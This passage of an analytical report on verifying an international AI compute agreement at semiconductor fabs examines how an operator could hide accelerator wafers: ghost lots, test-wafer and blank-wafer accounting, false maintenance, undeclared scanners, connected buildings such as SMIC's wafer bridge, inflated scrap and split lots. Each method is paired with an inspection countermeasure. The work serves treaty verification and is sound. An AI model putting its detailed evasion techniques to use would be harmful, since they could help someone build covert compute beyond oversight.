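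An inspectorate could not detect an excess of that size by comparing the fab with the industry average. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb and also appears in Sato's report on the same company from five years earlier. Chen and Lee, writing when many fabs used 8-inch wafers, cite a range of 0.1 to 3 test wafers for every product wafer. For the reference fab, that range would mean from 36,000 to more than a million test wafers a year.

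The test-wafer share also changes for innocent reasons. According to Sato, fabs use about as many test wafers in a downturn as in a boom. If the reference fab's product starts fell by one-fifth, that alone would raise the share from 20% to 24%. New plants need especially large numbers of test wafers, according to the president of RS Technologies in TrendForce's *RS Technologies to Expand Monthly Capacity of Reclaimed Wafers* (2024).

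The quality of the wafers bought as test wafers is a better clue. Wafer makers grade new wafers by properties such as purity, oxygen content and electrical resistance, and sell those that miss the standard cheaply as test wafers. These would probably yield fewer working accelerator dies, so the operator would prefer full-quality wafers. The operator would therefore need to explain an invoice for test wafers at full price, or a box of test wafers that met the full standard.

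### Counting from the floor

Ghost lots don't appear in the declared ledger, so sampling declared lots can't find them. Inspectors have to start on the factory floor, choosing carriers there and checking each one against the declared records. Any carrier without an entry is an anomaly. MIRI, the research institute behind the draft treaty, has proposed a similar approach, using video cameras and manual spot checks in which inspectors count chip components at different stages of production.

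The reference fab's 90,000 product wafers in process fill 3,600 carriers. Chen and Lee write that a fab with this output may hold 30,000 test wafers or more, which would fill another 1,200. If the operator spread 100 ghost lots evenly over a year and each took three months, about 25 of them would be in the building on any given day. Inspectors who visited once a month would have about three chances to find each lot, or 300 chances in all. If they checked 48 random carriers out of 4,800 on each visit, the chance of missing every ghost lot all year would be:

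> (1 − 48/4,800)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

That gives a 95% chance of detection from checking about 580 carriers a year, not much more than the 425 declared lots that inspectors would have to examine to find 100 false ones. For ten ghost lots, they would need to check about 460 carriers a month, nearly a tenth of the total. It is debatable whether so few lots would justify the effort. In its post on covert projects, MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring in any case, for instance because states had hidden them before the agreement began.

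The calculation assumes that the operator cannot move ghost lots before inspectors arrive, so the visits have to be unannounced. It also assumes that inspectors recognize a ghost lot when they pick one, which they cannot do reliably from the carrier's label alone. The operator could give a ghost lot the number of a declared lot elsewhere in the building, label its carrier as test wafers, or put a few hidden wafers in the empty slots of a declared carrier. IEEE reports that many fabs can now handle several lots in one carrier, so a mixed carrier would not be suspicious in itself.

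Inspectors need to count the wafers and read the identification mark scribed on each one. Two wafers with the same mark would reveal a copied identity. A mark that isn't in the declaration would reveal a ghost lot, as would an unmarked wafer if the agreement required marks on all of them. Looking at the wafers also helps, because a half-finished accelerator wafer has a grid of large rectangles, while a wafer used to measure film thickness can be plain. This visual check is weaker for engineering lots, which are experimental runs that may carry real chip patterns, so the operator would have to declare those lots separately.

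The readers and cameras must belong to the inspectorate, because the operator's own readers feed the software that produces the false records. Permanent readers at storage racks and machine entrances could check every carrier, which would make sampling unnecessary. They could record only the marks, so that the inspectorate could count wafers without learning the details of customers' designs. No fab has installed such equipment for an AI agreement, and operators would want proof that it did not contaminate wafers or delay production.

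### The blank-wafer balance

Blank wafers offer a second check, which does not depend on finding the ghost lots. Over a year, the new wafers that a fab receives must equal those it uses, plus any increase in its unused stock:

> new blanks received = product starts + new test wafers + increase in blank stock

The equation leaves out reclaimed wafers because the fab counted them when it first bought them. If the reference fab runs no ghost lots and its stock does not change, it receives 378,000 new blanks, of which 360,000 are for products and 18,000 are for tests. Running enough ghost lots to reach the larger goal amount raises the total to 380,632.

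The operator would declare buying 378,000 wafers, so the check works only if wafer suppliers report their deliveries separately. Published statistics are too coarse to replace those reports. SEMI (2023), the industry association that compiles data on silicon shipments, counts new test wafers together with product wafers and rounds the world total to the nearest million square inches. One million square inches is about 9,100 twelve-inch wafers, more than three times the number of hidden starts.

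Supplier documents have contradicted a government's explanation before. Baker cites a case in which Syria told the IAEA that it had bought some material to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers, which Syria did not control, gave the purpose as acid filtration.

The balance must be accurate enough for 2,632 wafers to stand out from ordinary mistakes. Suppose the inspectorate accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 95% chance of detection. By the usual statistical rule, the hidden amount must then be at least 3.3 times the standard error, which measures the typical size of the mistakes:

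> 2,632 / 3.3 ≈ 800 wafers

This standard error is 0.2% of the 378,000 blanks. To detect the smaller goal amount, the standard error would have to be no more than 80 wafers, or 0.02%. Deliveries and product starts come in whole boxes and lots, so inspectors should be able to count both almost exactly. Most of the error would come from the test wafers. Inspectors would have to account for the 18,000 new test wafers to within about 4% to detect the larger amount, and to within 0.4% to detect the smaller.

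An operator could account for its extra blanks in several ways:

| Where the blanks come from on paper | False figure | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of new test wafers | 20,632 used instead of 18,000 | Tracing marked test wafers until the fab discards them |
| Unused stock | 2,632 blanks still in the warehouse | Counting the boxes |
| Savings on test wafers | 18,000 new ones used instead of 15,000 | Worn-out test wafers that are too thin, and reclaim companies' records |

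The false stock would be easy to overlook, because 2,632 wafers would last the fab less than three days. An operator could also buy that many before the agreement took effect. Inspectors would have to count the unopened boxes on the first day and at the end of every accounting period.

Savings on test wafers are harder to detect, because the fab's total purchases would match what an honest fab might buy. If 80% of test wafers are reclaimed, the average wafer is used five times, once when new and four times after reclaiming. Reclaiming each wafer once more would reduce the number of new wafers the fab needs from 18,000 to 15,000 a year, freeing 3,000 blanks, more than enough for the larger goal amount. The declared practice would not look unusual, since RS Technologies' president says a wafer can be reclaimed about ten times.

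The extra reclaim leaves a physical trace. Sato (2020), in an earlier *Company Research and Analysis Report*, gives a new 12-inch wafer's thickness as 775 micrometers, plus or minus 25. Each reclaim removes 5 to 10 micrometers, and a test wafer remains usable down to about 700. The tolerance is too wide for inspectors to tell from one wafer's thickness whether it has been through four reclaims or five. The average thickness of 100 discarded wafers would have a standard error of at most about 1.5 micrometers, so a difference of 5 would be detectable. Inspectors would need to have measured wafers from the same supply when they were new.

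An inspectorate could confirm the number of cycles from reclaim companies' records. Chamness's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast* counted only 20 of these companies, down from 29 in 2008, so the inspectorate could plausibly collect reports from all of them. But fabs also recycle test wafers internally, and no outside company has a record of that.

Individual marks would remove most of this uncertainty. The inspectorate could read the mark on every new blank as it arrived and require the operator to account for each one as a product wafer, a test wafer still in use or a discarded wafer. Semiconductor Digest recommended in 2008 that test wafers keep the same mark for life, with reclaim companies scribing it again in the same position after polishing. This was meant to save money, but it would also let inspectors identify which wafers were missing instead of estimating how many. At the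 reference fab, they would need to read about 1,000 new marks a day, or 40 boxes of 25 wafers.

### A supplier under the same government

A government that helps a fab cheat might also control the company that makes its wafers. The supplier could then leave the same 2,632 wafers out of its delivery reports. The balance would close, and checking with the supplier would reveal no more than the fab's own false purchase records.

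The objection is realistic. RS Technologies is Japanese, but an affiliate in China makes new 12-inch wafers. The affiliate is a joint venture, and Sato lists a state-owned company and funds linked to a city government among the partners. According to RS Technologies' *Financial Results FY2025/12 3Q* (2025), the affiliate planned to increase its capacity from 110,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 150,000 in 2026, and eventually to 300,000. The reference fab needs about 31,500 a month, so one partly state-owned plant could supply the whole fab, though its ownership doesn't imply wrongdoing.

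Hiding the wafers would also be easier at the supplier than at the fab. The larger goal amount requires about 220 blank wafers a month, or 0.15% of the output planned for 2026. Wafer makers slice several hundred wafers from each silicon crystal, and the share that meets the standard for chips varies with how the crystal grew. A plant could therefore record 220 good wafers a month as rejects without noticeably changing its reject rate.

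One answer is to inspect the supplier as well. Baker describes how the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran extended inspections beyond the usual nuclear plants. The IAEA was to continuously monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills, along with the places that made its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran also had to seek approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. The deal is a useful precedent because it covered domestic suppliers that Iran controlled. However, it was made under heavy pressure and did not last, although Iran complied for some years. An AI agreement could likewise place cameras and exit monitoring at wafer plants, as Baker suggests for the most centralized suppliers, but each additional plant would raise the cost and have suppliers of its own.

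Counting the blanks at the fab would be simpler. If inspectors read every mark as staff unboxed the wafers, the balance would no longer depend on the supplier's figures. The operator would then have to bring its extra blanks in by another entrance, and their marks would be missing from the inspectorate's list. Since a ghost lot spends about three months in the line, mark readers on the factory floor would have many chances to detect it, even if the government controlled every wafer supplier in the country.

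## After-hours runs, undeclared tools and connected buildings

Making hidden wafers takes machine time as well as blank wafers. A leading fab runs around the clock, so it has no idle night hours to use for secret production. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to the US Congress on export controls, puts machines at 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, so an owner has good reason not to leave them idle. An "after-hours" run therefore has to take place during time that the operator's records describe as something other than production.

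One secret shift would not be enough to finish an accelerator wafer. A wafer with 100 mask layers takes at least 100 days on a line that runs around the clock. If a lot advanced at the same pace but only during an eight-hour shift each night, it would need at least 300 nights. The operator would have to find machine time for every step of the route, over many months.

The total is small, however. The larger goal amount takes 2,632 wafer starts, about 0.7% of the reference fab's 360,000, or a little over two and a half days of full production. Spread evenly over the year and over all the machines, that comes to:

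> 0.0073 × 24 hours ≈ 10.5 minutes a day on each machine

The smaller goal amount takes about one minute a day. Both figures assume that a hidden wafer needs as much processing as the average declared one. An accelerator with many layers would probably need somewhat more processing.

### Where the minutes come from

Idle capacity is the easiest source of hidden wafers. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. If the reference fab's 360,000 wafer starts a year were also 93.7% of its capacity, it could start about 24,000 more, roughly nine times what the larger goal amount requires. An operator that diverted only the larger goal amount would report 93.7% utilization when the true figure was 94.4%.

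SMIC's figure is a company-wide average, so it can overstate the slack on the machines that matter. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe a shortage on SMIC's most advanced lines. On a full line, a hidden lot delays a declared one, so some customer waits longer for its wafers and the operator needs an excuse for the lost output.

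| Cover for the machine time | What the operator records | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle slots | The machine was waiting for work | Instruments on the machine |
| Engineering time | Staff were running an experiment | Accelerator masks in use at every layer of the route |
| Maintenance | The machine was out of service | Parts, service visits and the test wafers run afterwards |
| A declared slowdown | The fab ran below its capacity | Electricity use, and customers with unfilled orders |

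An operator could also hide production by declaring a false slowdown. Suppose it reports that an accident stopped the fab for two and a half days, but keeps the fab running. No wafer goes from blank to finished in that time, but every lot in the building moves two and a half days further along than the records show, and over the year the fab can finish about 2,500 more wafers than it declares. An electricity meter read every hour would expose this, because a running fab uses far more power than a stopped one, so the operator would do better to declare a slightly slower pace all year.

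### Metering the whole site

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest using electricity monitoring and satellite images to confirm that a fab has shut down, and they see no technological obstacle to this. They rate surveillance and inspection of working fabs one grade lower, as still needing significant effort.

Hidden production of 0.7% is much harder to detect with a meter. By the rule used earlier for blank wafers, the inspectorate's estimate of the fab's output would need a standard error of no more than about 0.2%. Good electricity meters are nearly that accurate, but electricity use is only an indirect measure of wafer output. Much of a fab's power goes to air handling, cooling and pumps that run whether or not a wafer is present. If, for illustration, half the power varied with output, the hidden wafers would raise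 consumption by less than 0.4%. Inspectors would then have to predict the annual consumption of a fab with no hidden production to within about 0.1%.

A hot summer or an ordinary change in products could make that prediction wrong. If the average declared wafer had 80 mask layers, raising the average to 80.6 would use about as much extra machine time as producing the larger goal amount. Predictions of water and process gas use have the same weakness, since a new cleaning recipe or a better recycling plant changes how much the fab uses per wafer.

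Inspectors could also use the fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on its chip output, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes. Like commercial data on fab capacity, this bound would expose only a gross understatement, because the hidden wafers fit easily within the idle capacity.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about inspection than Barnett and colleagues, although Scher worked on both reports. They think inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits could start checking fabs for false capacity claims and unauthorized production in less than a year. That is plausible for large violations, but to detect ten minutes of unauthorized production a day, the inspectorate needs a measurement taken much closer to the wafer.

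### Counting exposures

The best place for one is the lithography machine, or scanner. An exposure is one printing of the photomask's pattern on one part of the wafer. The H100's die nearly fills the largest area a scanner can print at once, so each exposure makes one layer of one die. The larger goal amount therefore requires at least:

> 2,500 wafers × 100 layers × 63 dies ≈ 16 million exposures

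Exposures are separate events that a counter can record exactly, unlike electricity use, which varies with the weather. They are also unavoidable, because every patterned layer has to pass through a scanner. If each scanner prints 200 wafers an hour without a break, and every product has 100 layers, the reference fab needs at least 21 scanners. That is a small number compared with the roughly 1,200 production tools in Intel's typical fab, so the inspectorate could leave almost all the machines unmonitored.

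With only a simple total of scanner passes to explain, the operator could still attribute the extra passes to rework, which means stripping the photoresist off a badly printed layer and printing it again. Suppose the reference fab reprints 2% of its layers. Across 36 million scanner passes, that makes 720,000 reprints. The ghost lots would add about 260,000 passes, which the operator could present as a rise in rework from 2% to 2.7%, as might happen in a bad year.

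Hidden wafers stand out much more in the count if the instrument also records which mask is in the scanner. The reference fab starts about 75,800 accelerator wafers a year, so 2,632 hidden ones would add 3.5% to the use of the accelerator masks, compared with 0.7% to the use of all masks.

Inspectors could then compare the layers. Rework should be heaviest on the layers that are hardest to print, whereas a hidden wafer needs every mask in the set. On an easy layer with 0.5% rework, an honest fab would reprint about 380 accelerator wafers a year. Ghost lots would raise the apparent number to about 3,000, or to around 640 for the smaller goal amount. A similar surplus on all 100 masks would be very hard to blame on printing errors.

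The operator could try to evade the instrument by using a second, unregistered set of masks. This would work only if the instrument did not flag unknown masks, so the inspectorate should treat any unknown mask as an anomaly. The inspectorate would need to see only each mask's identification code, not its pattern, but it would first have to confirm which product each code belonged to. Scanner makers would probably have to help build the instrument, since the inspectorate could not rely on the operator's own software.

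### Maintenance that never happened

Maintenance is good cover for hidden production because machines need a lot of it and aren't expected to produce wafers during it. At 200 wafers an hour, the hidden lots would need about 1,300 hours of scanner time a year, or roughly five hours a month on each of 21 scanners, which would not look strange as extra maintenance.

A false maintenance entry in the log would have to match the machine's physical state. During real maintenance, an etching machine's chamber may be open, with its process gas turned off, and a scanner's exposure count should not rise except during tests. Technicians use up parts, and they usually run control wafers before production resumes, so a false entry would also need test results. Some parts wear out according to how many wafers the machine has processed, so a machine that did hidden work would need its next service earlier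 than expected from the log.

Grouping several hidden lots into one false maintenance session would require fewer lies. But the lots would spend longer in the fab while they waited for the session, and carriers waiting together would give inspectors on the floor more to find.

Toolmakers also keep their own records. According to McGuire, companies from US allies still keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's, and China probably could not keep its deep-ultraviolet scanners running without service from ASML. These scanners print most layers of every modern chip. An operator that invented a major repair would need matching visit reports and parts orders from the toolmaker. Routine work by the fab's own technicians would leave no such outside evidence.

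Export controls can reduce this evidence. US rules led American toolmakers to stop all maintenance support at advanced Chinese fabs, and McGuire wants allied governments to match the US restrictions. That would make advanced chips harder for China to produce, but it would also remove the outside engineers most likely to notice that a machine had been running while it was logged as out of service. Governments negotiating an agreement with inspections might want those engineers to return.

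### Machines missing from the declaration

Exposure counts cover only the scanners that inspectors know about. A scanner that prints 200 wafers an hour could handle about 1.75 million passes a year, and the larger goal amount needs 263,200, or 15% of that. One undeclared scanner would therefore have enough capacity, though an operator might need two or three because different layers need different types. The hidden lots could use declared machines for every other step.

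Undeclared machines at a declared fab are the second route Baker describes. Comparing the building with its declared layout, which nuclear inspectors call design information verification, could reveal the room that housed them. For data centers, Baker adds cameras and microphones that could detect construction work between visits, and satellite images of the outside. These would also suit a fab, since installing a scanner requires preparing a floor, power, cooling and a clean space around it.

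Baker would also have inspectors search for the machines themselves. At a data center, inspectors would count chips, read the identifiers of a selection and watch the exits so that nobody moves chips to a room already inspected. Chipmaking machines are harder to move. McGuire describes the most advanced scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet light, as the size of a bus, with more than 100,000 parts, and says that shipping one takes three Boeing 747s. Nobody will be able to move one to another room during an inspection. Inspectors would have more trouble recognizing an extra machine among 1,200, especially a smaller one for etching or cleaning.

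An extra machine may also have an innocent explanation. Chinese fabs often place a domestic machine beside the foreign one it is meant to replace and run the same experiments on both, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report on how Chinese companies evade US controls (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). An agreement would have to require the operator to declare experimental machines as well, or the operator could explain away any undeclared machine by calling it experimental.

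Purchase monitoring looks promising because so few companies sell chipmaking machines. McGuire counts five firms that hold 80% to 85% of the world market and are the only suppliers of several kinds of advanced equipment. Their sales records would cover most of the machines an operator could buy, except secondhand ones and those from domestic suppliers. Chinese toolmakers had only 14% of their home market in 2023, but their share was growing. An inspectorate could not treat a supplier's records as independent evidence if the supplier and the operator were under the same government.

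A sales record also shows who bought a machine, but not necessarily where it ends up. Patel and colleagues point out that a toolmaker can deliver a machine to a warehouse and the buyer can later move it into any fab. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, its investigation of equipment sales to China, the House Select Committee on the CCP likewise warns that Chinese companies can divert general-purpose machines from one fab to another.

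US export rules already contain parts of a remedy. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) directs suppliers to investigate when a less advanced fab orders equipment it should not need, or when a distributor with no factory orders a machine that the maker would normally install for the final user. For some shipments to restricted fabs, the rule also introduces advance notices, installation reports and yearly confirmations of how the fab uses the machine. The US government expected about 306 of each, taking five minutes apiece. An inspectorate could adopt the same sequence, provided its own staff checked that the machine was in the declared place.

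### The wafer bridge at SMIC

An operator may not need to hide a machine if an adjoining building has suitable ones. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that a wafer bridge connected two of SMIC's fabs, with an automated overhead track that could carry wafers between them. They wrote that, for production purposes, the two buildings formed a continuous clean room and were "effectively one fab".

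US export controls nevertheless treated the two buildings separately. One, which worked on advanced AI processors, was on the Entity List, a US register of organizations that face special export restrictions. The other could import a wider range of equipment because it officially ran only older processes. If wafers could cross the bridge, the restricted production line could use machines that its own building was not allowed to buy.

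Patel and colleagues present the wafer track between the buildings as a fact and include an image, but they do not document any wafer crossing it. They infer that the buildings shared advanced work, and they present this inference by asking whether anyone believes that nothing crosses. Some traffic is very likely, since a company would be unlikely to build a track and not use it. But the wafers could have been older products that either building was allowed to process. Proving evasion would require evidence that advanced wafers were processed on the less restricted machines.

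Later documents describe the buildings in more detail but add little about what moves between them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's November *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) identifies the restricted end of the bridge as SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line. The committee complained that officials presumed SMIC was obeying its license terms, "likely without verification". In December, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited "a recent report" on the bridge and wrote that SMIC "could easily" use the bridge to transfer US technology. His claim concerns only what SMIC could do, and it may rest on the same evidence as the SemiAnalysis article.

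Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China* identifies the other building as an old fab for 200-millimeter (8-inch) wafers, while the advanced line uses 300-millimeter ones. The article notes that the most critical machines exist only for the larger size. If this identification is correct, the bridge would be much less useful for sharing machines than Patel and colleagues imply. The Foreign Affairs Committee's letter mentions only "a non-restricted SMIC facility", so the building's identity remains uncertain.

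The policy analyst Greg Allen told ChinaTalk that wafer bridges also link plants of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, to its more advanced production. TSMC runs automated transport between its large fabs, so connected buildings are normal in chipmaking and not in themselves a sign of concealment.

### Where the declared boundary has to lie

The track matters more to an inspectorate than the unproven part of the SMIC case. If a declaration covered only one of two connected buildings, the operator could move hidden lots next door before a floor count, or print some of their layers there on scanners without counters. Even an older fab could print the upper wiring layers of an advanced chip, which are coarse enough for older machines, as long as it handled the right wafer size.

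The December 2024 US rule sets a sensible default. If a bridge, tunnel or other connection joins a building to one that makes advanced chips, the Federal Register text treats both as a single facility unless the US Commerce Department has issued an opinion clearing the connected building. Moolenaar objected that this created "a new loophole" that let American companies continue shipping advanced technology to blacklisted fabs connected to unlisted ones. The default is strict, so its effect depends largely on how readily officials grant the exception. Under an AI agreement, the inspectorate should make that decision and require physical evidence, such as a dismantled track, before accepting two connected buildings as separate.

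The declared boundary should therefore follow the routes a wafer can take, regardless of which company owns each building or what each building officially makes. Putting the buildings under separate companies would offer little protection. The House Foreign Affairs Committee notes that Chinese law lets the government compel the transfer of any item, and Patel and colleagues argue that companies can create new legal entities faster than regulators can list them.

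Either the operator could declare the whole connected complex as one fab with a single wafer ledger, or each building could have its own ledger. With separate ledgers, the inspectorate's readers on the bridge would record every wafer that crossed, so that a wafer leaving one ledger had to enter the other. A single ledger needs no readers on the bridge, but it covers more wafers and machines. In a complex of three fabs the size of the reference fab, the larger goal amount would fall from 0.7% of wafer starts to about 0.24%. That would make site-wide electricity metering even less useful, but it would not affect an exact count of wafers.

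Neither arrangement covers a neighboring fab that has no bridge to the declared one. Patel and colleagues describe a company called Pengjin, which is not under Entity List restrictions, building a clean room across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced chips that is. They suspect the two will share equipment, but again infer this from the location. Wafers in a closed carrier can be driven across a street in a van, so the inspectorate would have to watch the doors as well as the bridges. It would also need the right to visit nearby fabs that the operator had not declared.

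## Inflated scrap and split lots

Ghost lots need blank wafers and machine time that the operator must explain away. An operator can avoid most of that trouble by declaring the wafers when they start, processing them openly and then falsifying the records of what happened to them. It can book good wafers as scrap, or it can split a lot partway through the line and omit some of the wafers from the records. The blank-wafer balance does not expose either method, because the operator declared every hidden wafer when it entered production.

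### Why fabs discard wafers

Leachman's university lecture notes, *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014), give two causes of wafer losses in the line. People or machines damage some wafers by mishandling them. Other wafers are processed incorrectly. A lot may skip or repeat a step, get the wrong recipe, or pass through a machine that has drifted out of control. Inspections along the route catch some of these errors, and an electrical test, usually just before the wafers leave the fab, catches others. Contaminated materials can also ruin wafers that every machine has processed correctly.

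A wafer recorded as scrap in a fab's software is not always physically unusable. *A Constraint-based Systems Approach to Line Yield Improvement in Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (Menon, 1994), a thesis on wafer losses at Intel, reproduces a questionnaire for the company's fabs. Its questions cover who may scrap a wafer, whether the limits are well defined, whether scrapped production wafers become engineering wafers, and whether the fab has a procedure for returning wafers to production. Intel's answers are confidential, but the questions suggest that a scrapped wafer could stay in the building and in use. An operator could divert good wafers by recording them as scrap, storing them with the engineering wafers and later sending them to a packaging plant.

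How easily a false scrap entry can be detected depends on when it is made. If the operator books a wafer as scrap halfway along the route but keeps processing it, the remaining steps are hidden production, and the scanners' exposure counters would record more wafers at the last layers than the ledger shows as remaining. The operator would be harder to catch if they finished the wafer and then recorded a failure at the final electrical test, because all the machine logs would be true.

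But the false entries would then be concentrated at one step. The reference fab's real scrap is about 3,800 accelerator wafers a year. If a third of those failed the final test (an assumption for illustration), 2,500 false entries would roughly triple the recorded failures at that step, from about 1,270 to 3,770.

### Whether the scrap rate would show it

Booking 2,500 good wafers as scrap raises the reference fab's reported scrap from 18,000 wafers to 20,500, or from 5.0% of starts to 5.7%. Booking 250 raises it to 5.07%. An inspectorate's chance of noticing the increase depends on how much an honest fab's scrap varies from year to year.

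If every wafer had the same 5% chance of ending up as scrap, independently of the others, the annual total would follow a binomial distribution. Its standard deviation, the typical size of the random variation, would be:

> √(360,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 130 wafers

If wafers failed independently, a surplus of 2,500 would be 19 standard deviations, far too many for chance. But their failures are linked. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), a paper on tracing bad wafers to their causes, notes that wafers share their processing with others in the same lot or batch. One wrong recipe can ruin a whole lot, and one bad delivery of chemicals can ruin hundreds. Fab engineers call such a burst an excursion and the steady background of losses the baseline.

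Suppose that 9,000 wafers, half of the reference fab's scrap, come in bursts of 250 (ten lots), which makes 36 bursts a year. The number of independent events in a year typically varies by about its square root, which here is 6, so the scrap total varies by about 6 × 250 = 1,500 wafers. The surplus of 2,500 is now only 1.7 standard deviations. An honest fab would have a surplus at least that large by chance about one year in twenty.

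The table repeats the calculation for other burst sizes and for accelerator wafers alone, on the assumption that each burst affects a single product.

| Size of each burst | Standard deviation, whole fab | Surplus of 2,500, in standard deviations | Standard deviation, accelerators only | Surplus of 2,500, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bursts | 130 | 19 | 60 | 42 |
| 25 wafers | 480 | 5.2 | 220 | 11 |
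| 250 wafers | 1,500 | 1.7 | 690 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 wafers | 3,000 | 0.8 | 1,380 | 1.8 |

Under the rule used earlier for blank wafers, the surplus must be at least 3.3 standard deviations to be detected. In the scrap total for the whole fab, it falls below that threshold once the bursts exceed about 63 wafers, or two and a half lots. Accelerator scrap is more sensitive, because the same 2,500 wafers raise its rate from 5.0% to 8.3%. The inspectorate should therefore ask for scrap figures by product. To spread the false entries over other products, an operator would also have to give accelerator wafers a false device name. The smaller goal amount of 250 wafers would go undetected even in the product figures, because it is only 1.1 standard deviations when each burst is one lot.

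### TSMC's contaminated photoresist

Real bursts can be far larger than any in the table. According to TSMC's annual report, the company discovered on January 19, 2019, that unqualified photoresist had contaminated wafers at a fab in Taiwan. The company put the loss at 3.4 billion New Taiwan dollars. The same note in the accounts covers a computer virus outbreak in August 2018, less than six months earlier.

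In a statement that February, TSMC (2019) said one component of a batch of photoresist had been treated abnormally, which created a foreign polymer that affected wafers on its 12- and 16-nanometer lines. The company noticed the problem only when the wafers deviated from their normal yield. It expected to lose about 550 million US dollars of revenue in the first quarter and to recover it in the second by replacing the scrapped wafers.

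The statement does not give the number of wafers. AnandTech's *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* cites media reports of 10,000 to 30,000, which TSMC never confirmed. In the reference fab, that would be between 3% and 8% of a year's starts, and at least four times the larger goal amount. Dividing the lost revenue by those numbers gives $18,000 to $55,000 per wafer. That seems high for a process that was no longer TSMC's newest, so the true number of wafers may have been larger. An inspectorate therefore could not work out the number of scrapped wafers from a company's published accounts, even after a well-publicized accident.

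An operator would struggle to invent a burst of scrap this size. TSMC had to tell investors about the accident and agree on new delivery dates with each affected customer, and the supplier presumably had records of the bad batch. Adding good wafers to a real burst would be easier. TSMC decided to scrap more wafers than it first estimated, to protect the quality of what it delivered. This was an ordinary precaution, and nothing suggests that TSMC kept any of the wafers, but it shows that the number of wafers a fab condemns after an accident depends partly on judgment and can rise weeks later for good reasons. If a dishonest operator condemned 12,500 accelerator wafers when only 10,000 were bad, the 2,500 good ones would meet the larger goal amount.

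The operator might even keep some of the doubtful wafers. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (2014), a tutorial on fake and substandard chips, reports that out-of-specification and defective parts already enter the supply chain. Such parts may work at first but fail early. A commercial customer would reject them, but a secret data center could use them and replace the ones that fail.

### Small entries and falling scrap rates

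A fab can also record false scrap in entries too small to trigger an investigation. Menon found that most of Intel's factories investigated a loss only if it exceeded a threshold of around five wafers in a low-volume fab, or between ten and twenty in a larger one. Inspectors would have no investigation report to check for entries below the threshold. Hiding the larger goal amount in five-wafer entries would take 500 entries a year, or about ten a week, in a fab that honestly scraps about 350 wafers a week.

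Fabs may well investigate more losses today, and an agreement could require them to state a cause for every scrapped wafer. But staff at some of Intel's fabs found reviews of wafer losses intimidating, and felt that the reviews would encourage people to pass faulty wafers to the next step instead of scrapping them. If inspectors treated every loss as suspicious, even an honest fab's records could become less accurate.

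The inspectorate would also need a single definition of scrap. Menon's format for comparing Intel's fabs has separate rows for test wafers, engineering wafers, losses from natural disasters and wafers on which no die works, because one fab might count them in its line yield and another might not. Without a single definition, an operator could explain a rise in scrap from 5.0% to 5.7% as a change in what it counted.

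Inspectors could make the statistical test more sensitive by setting aside every burst of scrap with a proven cause and testing only the baseline. The wafers in a real burst should share a machine, a recipe or a batch of material, which inspectors can check. With those bursts removed, a sudden rise of 2,500 wafers would stand out.

A gradual change in the scrap rate would not stand out to inspectors. Scrap rates usually fall as engineers learn a process. If the reference fab's true rate fell from 5.0% to 4.3%, the operator could go on reporting 5.0% and keep 2,500 good wafers a year without any rise in the reported rate. To detect that, inspectors would have to examine the discarded wafers.

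### How lots split and merge

In fab software, a lot is a parent record with each wafer listed beneath it, according to the *General Semiconductor Model*, a customer guide from the software company Critical Manufacturing. When staff split a lot, some wafers move to a new record, the child lot, which can follow its own route in its own carrier. A merge puts wafers from two lots under one record.

Fabs split lots for ordinary reasons. If a scanner prints a layer badly on five wafers, staff may separate those five for rework while the others wait. Engineers split lots to try two recipes on otherwise identical wafers. They may also send a few wafers ahead through a risky step to check the result before committing the rest. Critical Manufacturing (2025) lists send-ahead runs and "stand-alone" splits and merges among its software's functions, along with instructions to skip a step, scrap a wafer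 or put it on hold.

Some merges have nothing to do with experiments. *Multiproduct Lot Merging–Splitting Algorithms for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (Bang, Kim and Choi, 2012) describes a fab that makes many products to order. Two lots can travel as one if their routes and processing conditions match for the next several operations, and then separate again. Such a fab would split and merge lots all the time, so the number of splits is not in itself a sign of diversion.

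### Five wafers that vanish

Take one accelerator lot of 25 wafers in the reference fab. After 60 of its 100 layers, engineers split off five wafers to test a new etching recipe. The remaining 20 continue as normal. The operator wants to keep the five, and it has several ways to account for them:

| How the five vanish | What the operator records | Count that still closes | Where a gap appears |
|---|---|---|---|
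| False merge | The five rejoined the other 20 | Stock in process: 25 on paper | The carrier, which holds 20 |
| Scrap entry | The experiment ruined the five | Wafer ledger: 25 started = 20 finished + 5 scrap | The scrap store, which is five short |
| Dummy wafers | The five rejoined the other 20, and all 25 finished | Carrier count and wafer ledger: 25 | The dies, since five of the wafers have none that work |

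Each carrier has a slot map, a list of which positions hold a wafer, and Critical Manufacturing's guide recommends checking it against the carrier. After a false merge, the next machine would detect five empty slots. If the operator suppressed that warning, the packaging plant would still receive 20 wafers against a record of 25. A false merge therefore only delays detection, although a few weeks might be enough to get the five wafers out of the building.

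Dummy wafers can fill the slots that diverted wafers leave empty. The guide notes that checking slots can be more reliable and cheaper than reading each wafer's identification mark at every step. That is sensible for avoiding mix-ups, but a slot check shows only whether a slot is filled, so a fab that relied on it could overlook a substituted wafer.

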